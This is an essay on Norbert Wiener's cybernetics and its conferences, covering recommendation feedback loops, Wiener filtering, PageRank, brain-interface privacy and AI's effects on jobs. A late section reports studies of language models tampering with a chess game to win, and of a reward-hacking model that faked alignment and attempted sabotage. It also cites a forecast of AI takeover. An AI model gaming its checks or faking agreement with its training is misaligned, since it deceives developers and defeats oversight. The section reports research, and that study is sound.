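Pangaro turned Pickering's proposal into a programme. In *Wiener + Macy Meetings + AI = Piloting a New Course = #NewMacy*, presented at the Chennai meeting, Pangaro (2021) attacked what he called "Today's AI", the algorithms with which large internet platforms decide what people see. He complained that users of Google's PageRank cannot learn why it offered them a result, users of YouTube's "Up Next" cannot question or redirect it, and users of Facebook's News Feed can decline options but not define them.

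Pangaro thought that designers had built these products on the assumptions that information is objective and that intelligence sits inside a person or a computer. He argued that cybernetics treats intelligence as a feature of the interaction between the two. He wanted to replace one-way selection with conversation. In his example, a person looking for dinner should be able to ask why Luigi's Pizza is the best, whether it serves gluten-free pizza, and why they might like a particular new dish. One of his models was *Colloquy of Mobiles*, a 1968 installation by the British cybernetician Gordon Pask in which machines converse and cooperate.

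For a developer, this is more definite than anything in the Boston keynotes. But chatbots now answer all three questions fluently, and a chatbot's explanation of why Luigi's is best can have nothing to do with why the system ranked it first. Pangaro asked for "transparency of intent" as well as conversation, but he did not say how a user could check that an explanation gives the system's actual reasons.

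The #NewMacy initiative began in March 2020, sixteen months before this keynote. *Awakening Cybernetics* (Pangaro and Temizel, 2022) describes its first five formal meetings. The first, in September 2020, was about why cybernetics can't tame pandemics. The organisers used "pandemics" to cover racism and harmful technology as well as disease. Three more meetings in the autumn of 2021 dealt with AI, and the fifth, in July 2022, with how people can live with constant uncertainty. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *#NewMacyMeetings*, the organisers planned to influence designers, teachers and businesses from the bottom up by building examples of better software. They deliberately avoided lobbying for regulation.

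*#NewMacy Tour* (Pangaro, 2025) reports that the group had held more than 120 conversations by September 2025. It had also run sessions at a yearly symposium on systemic design and created a $5,000 prize for students at Carnegie Mellon, which drew 30 entries. An exhibition on the shared history of cybernetics and AI is due in 2027. The Laboratory for Cybernetics' *2025 #NewMacy Cybernetics Prize Winners Announced* (2026) names two projects that tied for first prize. One, by Fas Lebbie, is about giving people in Africa more data and more choice over the future of mining. The group has clearly kept a conversation going, as Pickering wanted. But *#NewMacy Tour* lists no working replacement for any of the three products Pangaro criticised in 2021, although prototypes were the stated aim.

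Some scholars would not welcome a revival. Pangaro and Temizel quote Geof Bowker, who described cybernetics as a "universal discipline" with an "imperialist rhetoric". They reply that later cyberneticians, who counted themselves as part of what they observed, gave up any such ambition. Anna-Verena Nosthoff's objection is different. According to the Institute of Network Cultures' *Interview with Anna Verena Nosthoff* (2026), she does not want to save cybernetics and studies the power its principles already exert, often out of sight. If she is right, the platforms Pangaro attacks themselves descend from cybernetics.

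### A feedback loop in online radicalisation

Devin Proctor took the idea of a feedback loop to a particular social problem. IEEE lists his paper in the Chennai proceedings as "Cybernetics and Digital Whiteness: Exposure to Radicalization through Feedback Loops". A small model with invented numbers shows how a loop of this kind can work. Let x be the share of extremist clips in what a person watches on a video site. Each week the site offers more of whatever the person watched the week before, so that

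x(n+1) = x(n) + k·x(n)·(1 − x(n)),

where k measures how strongly the site responds. If x starts at 5% and k is 0.5, the share rises to 7%, 11%, 16%, 22%, 31%, 41% and then 54% in the seventh week. With k at 0.1 it reaches only 9% in the same time. A person who starts at zero stays there.

Nobody in this model sets out to radicalise anyone. The viewer chooses from the site's recommendations, which are based on the viewer's earlier choices. A developer who checked each recommendation separately would find it reasonable, since it always resembles what the viewer already watches. The harm shows only when someone follows the site and the viewer together over many weeks. The most useful lesson a developer can draw from the worldview reading is probably to test a system together with its users, for long enough to see the loop. Lowering k slows the rise in the share, but bringing the share back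 down requires a correction that works against the trend.

Neither Bateson nor Pickering gives a rule for deciding what belongs in the loop. Whittaker (2022), in *Rethinking Online Radicalization*, argues that "online radicalization" is a redundant concept because nobody can meaningfully separate online life from offline life. On this view, the loop should also include the viewer's friends and family, and Bateson would presumably have agreed. However, the developer controls k but not the friends, and once the loop includes everything, it is hard to tell whether the site made any difference.

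### The Melbourne papers

The Melbourne conference advertised thinking machines, but only one of the 17 papers in its proceedings, IEEE (2016), has the term in its title. Eleven of the papers are about control, estimation or networks, on subjects including a polymerisation reactor, the spread of epidemics and the filtering of quantum signals. Three apply cybernetics to management, and the other three are about river basins, body modification and how often people blink.

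These authors treated Wiener's methods as still useful. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a book on machine learning, goes further and describes his programme as the true predecessor of today's work on "embodied intelligence". It also notes that people now often take cybernetics to be mainly about feedback control. Cybernetics also includes, for example, Wiener's theory of filtering.

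### How Wiener's filter works

A filter in this sense is a rule for recovering a signal from noisy measurements. Suppose a gauge measures how far a river's flow is above or below normal. The true departure s averages zero and has a variance of 4. The gauge adds an error e, unrelated to s, which also averages zero and has a variance of 1. The engineer sees only the reading y = s + e, and estimates s by multiplying y by some number a. The mean squared error of the estimate is

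E(a) = 4(1 − a)² + a².

The first term is the part of the true signal that the estimate leaves out, and the second is the gauge error that it includes. The error is 1 if an engineer uses the reading unchanged (a = 1) and 4 if they ignore it (a = 0). It is smallest at a = 4/(4 + 1) = 4/5, where it is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8. So if the gauge reads 5, the best linear estimate is 4. The estimate is lower than the reading because a high reading usually reflects both a high river and an upward gauge error.

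Wiener also wanted to predict future values. If the flow some hours ahead has correlation r with the current flow, the best multiplier for the current reading becomes 4r/5 and the error becomes 4 − 16r²/5.

| Correlation with the future flow | Best multiplier | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 3.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.00 |

As the correlation falls, the best forecast moves closer to "normal", until the reading doesn't help at all. The correlation falls quickly when a pilot can turn at will, which probably explains why the wartime predictor was no use beyond a couple of seconds. Wiener's full method weights the whole past record in this way, calculating the weights from the correlations between measurements at different times.

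Wiener's report on the method was called *Extrapolation, Interpolation, and Smoothing of Stationary Time Series*. Pangaro's slides include a letter of 31 October 1946 from Wiener to George Forsythe at Boeing, in which Wiener says he is gratified that the report is no longer available to people who build controlled missiles. The letter is almost certainly his reply to the request that led to "A Scientist Rebels", so the paper he refused to hand over contained the mathematics that his engineering admirers value most.

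To use the Wiener filter, a developer has to specify what quantity a measurement stands for, how noisy the measurement is and how far ahead to estimate. The same reasoning applies when someone tests twenty AI models once each and picks the top scorer. That model's score probably reflects luck as well as ability, so it will tend to do worse on the next test.

But the formula assumes that the variances are known. If silt raises the gauge's error variance from 1 to 4, an engineer who keeps multiplying by 4/5 will have a mean squared error of 2.72 but believe it is 0.8. Minimizing squared error also means treating an estimate that is 2 too low the same as one that is 2 too high. That is a poor rule for a dam, where a low estimate is more dangerous to the people living below.

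### River basins

"Managing River Basins with Thinking Machines" is by Abubakr Muhammad, an electrical engineer in Lahore. In *Hydro-informatics and Smart Infrastructures*, Muhammad (2025) writes that to handle a basin's complexity with data, engineers have to gather information on a large scale and reduce the model of the basin until they can reason with it. The MIT Tata Center's *A Smart Water Grid for the Indus Basin* (2016) describes his wider project. In it, Muhammad credits a colleague's knowledge of the basin's history and geography with helping to form the project's vision.

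A river basin can be studied both with Wiener's methods and through his way of seeing systems. Control theory routinely handles flows, delays and gauge errors. But farmers who learn that a forecast decides their share of water may plant different crops or pump from wells, and then the old records no longer describe the river. Control theory can help an engineer refit the model, though the farmers can adapt again. It cannot determine which farmers should get less water.

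### PageRank and opinions

"PageRank and Opinion Dynamics", by Anton Proskurnikov, Roberto Tempo and Ming Cao, connects Google's method for ranking web pages with a model of how people influence one another. Proskurnikov and Tempo explain the connection in a later survey, *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks* (2017). PageRank models a person who clicks links at random but, with probability m at each step, jumps to any page, linked or not. Google used m = 0.15. A page's rank is the share of time this person spends on it.

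In the opinion model of the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen, each person repeatedly mixes the opinions of those they listen to with their own starting opinion. Suppose the starting opinion always gets a weight of 0.15, and there are three people: A listens only to B, while B and C listen only to A. If each person were a web page linking to the person they listen to, the PageRanks of A, B and C would be 0.49, 0.46 and 0.05. If A starts with the opinion 1 and the others with 0, the three opinions settle at 0.54, 0.46 and 0.46. Their average is 0.49, which is A's PageRank. A page's PageRank therefore equals the average weight that its starting opinion would have in everyone's final opinion. The Melbourne paper extends PageRank using the general form of the model, in which some people are more open to influence than others.

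Friedkin and Johnsen's model also addresses a question the psychologist Robert Abelson raised in the 1960s about what one must assume to get lasting division. In simpler models, where people only average the opinions around them, a connected group nearly always ends in agreement. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, people's attachment to their starting opinions is enough to keep them divided. According to Proskurnikov and Tempo, experiments on small and medium-sized groups support the model. Researchers still build on it, as in *Countering Election Sway* (2025).

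The mathematics partly answers Pangaro's complaint about PageRank. Anyone with the link data can work out that A ranks first because both B and C link to it. The mathematics also shows how much the ranks depend on m. If a designer raises m from 0.15 to 0.5, C's rank rises from 0.05 to 0.17 even though the links stay the same. A developer can see from this that raising m shifts influence from popular pages to obscure ones, but can't learn which value of m would be fair.

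### Protecting signals from the brain

Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2014) used both Wiener's mathematics and his ethics in *Securing the exocortex*, a paper from the Boston meeting. An exocortex is a worn or implanted computer that supports a person's thinking. They studied brain–computer interfaces, which let a person control a machine through neural signals, and were concerned about "brain spyware", software that uses such an interface to find out things its wearer has not chosen to reveal.

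Other researchers had already shown that this was possible. In the version printed in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015), Bonaci and her co-authors describe an experiment with a commercially available headset. The experimenters showed people images and looked for a signal called the P300 in the brain's electrical response. They used the recordings to try to detect each person's four-digit PIN, bank details, month of birth and place of residence, and whether they recognised certain faces. A second team used images that flashed by too quickly for conscious perception.

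Bonaci and colleagues treated the attack as a problem in communication. The private fact is like a message, the brain's response carries it, and the spyware is an unwanted receiver. Prevention then resembles information hiding, in which a sender tries to keep an eavesdropper from recovering a message. Adding noise would hide more of the private fact but also make the signal less useful to the wearer, as the river gauge's numbers show. If a signal of variance 4 and noise of variance 1 both follow the bell curve, each reading carries ½·log₂(1 + 4/1), or about 1.16 bits. Raising the noise variance to 4 cuts this to 0.5 bits, but it also raises the smallest possible mean squared error in estimating the signal from 0.8 to 2. A wearer who steers a wheelchair with the same signal would notice the loss of accuracy.

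A better design would pass on only the information the wheelchair needs. Information theory can't determine which information the device may use, so Bonaci and colleagues added a set of principles for the appropriate use of an exocortex, influenced by Wiener's ethical writing. With the theory and the principles together, a developer can measure how much each signal reveals and release no more than the task requires. The hard cases are those in which the task itself is intrusive. Bonaci and colleagues note that companies can also use these interfaces for marketing. An advertiser who wants to know which faces or products a person recognises needs the same signal as the spyware.

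## Where the readings part, and what the evidence on AI shows

People who read Wiener for warnings, for a worldview or for engineering methods disagree most about cases where a machine does what its buyer wants but harms other people. Jobs are the clearest case, and Wiener gave a date for what he expected to happen to them.

### The forecast of unemployment

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener expected automatic machinery to take over assembly lines and clerical work within "ten to twenty years", or sooner if another war sped up its development. He predicted that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". According to Love and colleagues, he had acted on this fear in 1949. When a leading industrial corporation asked him for advice on automatic control, he refused and wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the car workers' union, offering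 to help the workers instead.

Wiener's forecast of mass unemployment did not come true within the twenty years he gave it. About a quarter of American workers had no job in 1933, compared with about one in twenty in 1970, when that period ended. His forecast was conditional. He told Reuther that automatic factories would be disastrous "in the hands of the present industrial setup", and in *Cybernetics* he called for a society based on values other than buying or selling. But the United States did not become such a society, so the condition does not explain the forecast's failure.

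Adamson told the Purdue workshop that Wiener was right about typesetting, but very early. Wiener had warned the typographers' union, and four decades later, in the mid-1980s, desktop publishing wiped out much of its members' work. Such a warning can be right about one trade without being right about the whole economy, because other trades may be hiring.

In their 2014 Boston keynote, printed in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, Conway and Siegelman argued that events were finally bearing Wiener out. They relied on Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT, who had reported that computing and robotics were now destroying jobs faster than they created them. Any such shift did not show up in American unemployment, which fell from about 6% in mid-2014 to about 3.5% in late 2019.

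### What the Purdue speakers expected

Most of the Purdue speakers were more interested in what happens to workers than in the number of jobs. According to the abstracts in IEEE's booklet, Adamson thought the usual question of which jobs people will need next wrongly assumes that there will always be jobs. He wanted to steer technology towards helping people work rather than replacing them.

Daniel Schiff, who studies technology policy at Purdue, thought this division too simple. Schiff offered five hypotheses about how advanced AI will affect workers, several of which could be true at once: creative freedom, cognitive overload, loss of meaning, surveillance and control, and job insecurity. Counting jobs would capture only the last. Love and colleagues imagine a truck driver who now supervises a small fleet of driverless trucks, still working in transport but no longer out on the open road.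 Under Adamson's rule, some machines would be acceptable even though they make people's work worse, because they leave them employed.

In a talk titled "Thank Goodness for Bad Jobs?", Jeremy Reynolds, a sociologist at Purdue, came closest to defending insecure work. Reynolds had studied Americans who earned money in early 2020 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Many gig workers use such platforms to top up their wages from other jobs, so the spread of precarious gigs can make individual workers less precarious. The collective article, which lists Reynolds as an author, mentions gig workers' lack of a minimum wage and sick leave but omits this benefit, so the workshop was evidently less united than its proceedings suggest.

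John Buchanan of the University of Sydney argued that education, the remedy nearly everyone proposes, cannot make up for economic policies that leave people without enough work, growth that depends on deepening inequality, or companies that corner digital markets. His alternatives included data cooperatives, modernised unions and measures of success that count mental as well as material wealth.

Ganapathy and Bennett (2021), in *Cybernetics and the Future of Work*, had been more hopeful at the Chennai meeting. They saw the pandemic as a chance to rebuild work around human values. Any plan would have to deal with technological, social, economic and environmental systems together, so they wanted a language that people from different disciplines could share, and they used the origins of cybernetics to illustrate it. Love and colleagues used this to frame the Purdue proceedings. A shared language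 would clear up misunderstandings, but it would not resolve the conflicts of interest, such as those created by monopolies, that make up most of the obstacles on Buchanan's list.

### Jobs in 2025 and 2026

The most recent figures come from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit set up to help workers adapt to AI. Their researchers projected the 2005 to 2019 trend in American white-collar employment forward and compared it with actual employment. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, there are about 31.9 million such jobs, some 1.5 million fewer than the trend predicts. The number has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers concluded that the shortfall came from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs.

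The shortfall is about 4.5% of the expected number of white-collar jobs, far smaller than the job losses of the 1930s. More than half of it depends on the trend line. If 700,000 jobs have disappeared since April 2023, the other 800,000 are jobs that would have been created if employment had followed the trend. If office employment would have grown 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, the shortfall would be about 1 million.

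The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Part of the problem began long before chatbots. In a study reported by ThePrint, Cline and Kaymak found that the rate at which unemployed graduates aged 22 to 27 find work has been falling since about 2000.

Comparing industries is more informative. In industries where AI use is widespread, the share of job postings open to beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed across the broader economy. Interest rates could explain this difference only if they hit the AI-using industries harder, which is possible because technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic. The figures are consistent with AI reducing openings for beginners, but they don't establish the size of the effect. The subtitle of the researchers' report, listed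 in Burning Glass Institute's *All Research*, makes a stronger claim, beginning "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers".

AI may be affecting pay more than employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, sorted 321 occupations by their use of AI, based on records of how people use Anthropic's AI model Claude. It then compared wage changes after 2023 in the heavily exposed occupations with those in the rest, so that anything affecting both groups equally would cancel out. Real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the exposed occupations, and by 10.7% among the lowest-paid quarter of workers. The study detected no effect on employment.

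This result fits Wiener's forecast less well than it fits his statement to Reuther that any labour competing with slave labour, human or mechanical, "must accept the conditions of work of slave labor". Competition from a machine can hold down a worker's pay without eliminating the job. Conway and Siegelman based their argument on unemployment, for which the evidence is weaker.

Buchanan wanted governments to look at under-employment as well as unemployment. Georgia CEO's *Nearly One-in-Four Workers 'Functionally Unemployed,' Says Ludwig Institute* (2026) gives a rate of 24.8% for November 2025 on a measure that includes both. This seems to match unemployment in the 1930s, but many of the people counted have jobs, because the measure includes those who want full-time work and can't find it, and those who earn poverty wages. The rate has also hovered around 25% for some time, so AI is unlikely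 to be the main cause.

The education remedy is well funded. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US started with more than $500 million, mainly for education and training, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. The group is also exploring corporate tax changes that would encourage firms to keep people working, which is closer to what Buchanan wanted.

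In *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey forecast, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect the American economy to create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They also estimate that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certification. If these estimates are right, education matters more than Buchanan allowed, though earning a certificate doesn't itself create a job.

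Zach Pearl's talk at Purdue was about art, but it also bears on the missing beginners' jobs. Pearl, a writer and designer, used Wiener's idea of negative feedback to argue that creative work needs error and failure, and that AI tools threaten to remove them. This is doubtful for artists, who can still fail when they use an image generator. The argument is stronger for junior office work, which Pearl's abstract does not mention. Employers give beginners routine tasks partly because mistakes in them do little harm. If AI does those tasks, beginners have fewer such mistakes to learn from. Irwin and Brown report that the Burning Glass researchers fear young workers will miss the experience they need to advance.

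Love and colleagues had one technical reason for optimism. They argued that AI can automate only the parts of a task for which good data exist, and that data on rare circumstances are scarce by definition, so machines would mostly assist people. Reinforcement learning has since loosened that limit. A model makes its own attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever scores well, so a developer who can score the results no longer needs a human example of every case. Computers can check software and formal proofs automatically, and models have improved very quickly at writing both. For such tasks, the developer's main difficulty is now finding a score that measures the right thing.

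### Machines that pursue the score

Wiener's bottle factory ruined its owner because it maximised output when he wanted profit. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, raised a similar problem at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. He also sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". That forecast depends on further assumptions, above all that people would fail to stop such models in time.

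An experiment with chess comes very close to Wiener's picture. Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, told language models to win against a chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. The experimenters did not specify that the models had to win by playing chess. Two models trained to reason at length, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, often tampered with the game instead of playing it. Two others, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tampered only when the experimenters told them that normal play would not work. Since these two were also able to cheat, a difference in ability cannot be the whole explanation.

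In training, whether cheating pays depends on the task. Suppose a model solves a programming task honestly with probability p, and an automatic check catches a cheat with probability c. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, training favours cheating when

1 − c > p.

If a check catches one cheat in five, cheating gets an average reward of 0.8. Honest work does better than that on a task the model solves 95% of the time, but much worse on one it solves 30% of the time. A more capable model has a higher chance of solving the task honestly (p), so its honest work is rewarded more often. It may also have a lower chance of being caught (c), because it cheats more skilfully. In Wiener's factory, greater ability only did harm once output exceeded what customers would buy. In trained models, it can help or harm, depending on whether the checks keep up.

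Wiener's picture also fits less well because his factory has one explicit purpose, and anyone who reads the program knows what the machine will try to do. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake agreement with its training and attempt sabotage, although the programming score rewarded none of this.

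When the researchers instead presented cheating during training as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour did not appear. The scoring was the same in both cases, so the score alone cannot determine what a trained model will do elsewhere. The experiment shows that this can happen but does not measure how often, because the researchers had supplied the knowledge of how to cheat. Still, a developer could correct the kind of error Wiener described, by writing down a better purpose, and not know what the training had produced.

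Wiener's own remedy for goals that nobody can write down is also limited by how well a person can judge the machine's work. He wanted an expert translator to act as critic and teach a translating machine, and developers do something similar when they train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. The ratings then serve as a score, so if the critic prefers fluent translations and misses some of the errors, training favours fluent translations with errors that the critic misses.

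*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes AI safety as "rediscovering cybernetics on new ground". It distinguishes uncertainty about people's norms from cases in which the norms are not yet settled. A model might reduce the uncertainty by learning from people's choices. Where people have not settled a norm, there is nothing for the model to learn, and they need a way to decide and to revise the decision later. The owner of the bottle factory knew that he wanted profit, but people have not yet settled whether a firm should let AI do the work from which its junior staff would have learned.

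### Who should act

Conway and Siegelman wrote that Wiener saw greater responsibility among scientists and engineers as the only solution. Nine years later, Love and colleagues at Purdue argued instead that governance, with real consequences for breaking agreed rules, offers "the only realistic way forward". They warned that a narrow focus on engineers can hide the role of business leaders and policymakers.

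Wiener knew that refusal alone was not enough. He told Reuther that if people like him merely stood aloof, the work would pass to others "much less friendly to organized labor", so he offered the union his help. The labour leaders he approached largely ignored him. *Extraction by Design* finds that ways for individuals to refuse AI are now "increasingly rare", because schools and employers press them to adopt it.

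Different harms probably need different remedies. When a model games its score, the developer has to act first, because only the developer can repair the check or change the training. One developer's restraint can't protect junior office jobs, because an employer who wants to replace staff can buy from someone else. Public rules bind every seller, but Love and colleagues concede that most lawmakers lack the technical knowledge to keep up and that companies have outsized influence on some governments.

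Public rules, like a helmsman, also depend on timely measurement. The US government suspended its collection of labour data when it shut down in autumn 2025, and it never published the October household survey figures. Even complete statistics can miss jobs that new technologies create, according to Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs*.

### Signs of influence

There is little sign that the Wiener meetings changed what anyone outside them did. Ganapathy and Bennett's paper has two citations in Scopus, a large index of academic publications. One is from the Purdue article, co-written by Love and Adamson, two of the 2021 volume's three editors.

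The engineering standard most clearly linked to the conferences is IEEE 7010, which recommends how to assess the effects of autonomous systems on human well-being. Love and colleagues cite it, and two of them, Schiff and John Havens, had helped write a paper introducing it. The standard was published in 2020, three years before the Purdue workshop, so any influence ran from the standard to the workshop. The Boston or Melbourne meeting could have contributed to the standard, but nothing connects either of them to it.

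Wiener's place was uncertain even at Purdue. Love and colleagues considered arranging their article around his concepts but decided against it because much of the discussion had moved to present-day issues outside his concerns. The workshop did lead to a 2025 special issue built around their article, but the issue's editors note that the other papers "do not come from the same knowledge tradition".

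Writers on AI still use Wiener in all the ways the speakers did, and they have ways of learning about him other than the conferences. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) credits him with warning of AI before the term existed and cites Bynum for this. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) goes back to the Macy conferences and to Wiener's 1943 paper on purpose. *Evolving Intelligent Complex Systems via Intellicise Networks* (2026), an engineering paper, places him first in a line of control theorists and treats robots that learn by imitation as a continuation of cybernetics. The Australian National University has a School of Cybernetics devoted to reviving the field, and the school's *The new cybernetics* sets out its plan to adapt it for this century. Interest in Wiener is therefore poor evidence of 21CW's influence, since much of that interest could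 exist without the meetings.

The organisers expected the series to continue. Love and colleagues wrote that the next meeting would take place in Matsue, Japan, in May 2025, so the entry in the online conference calendar reflected a real plan, though the meeting probably never happened.
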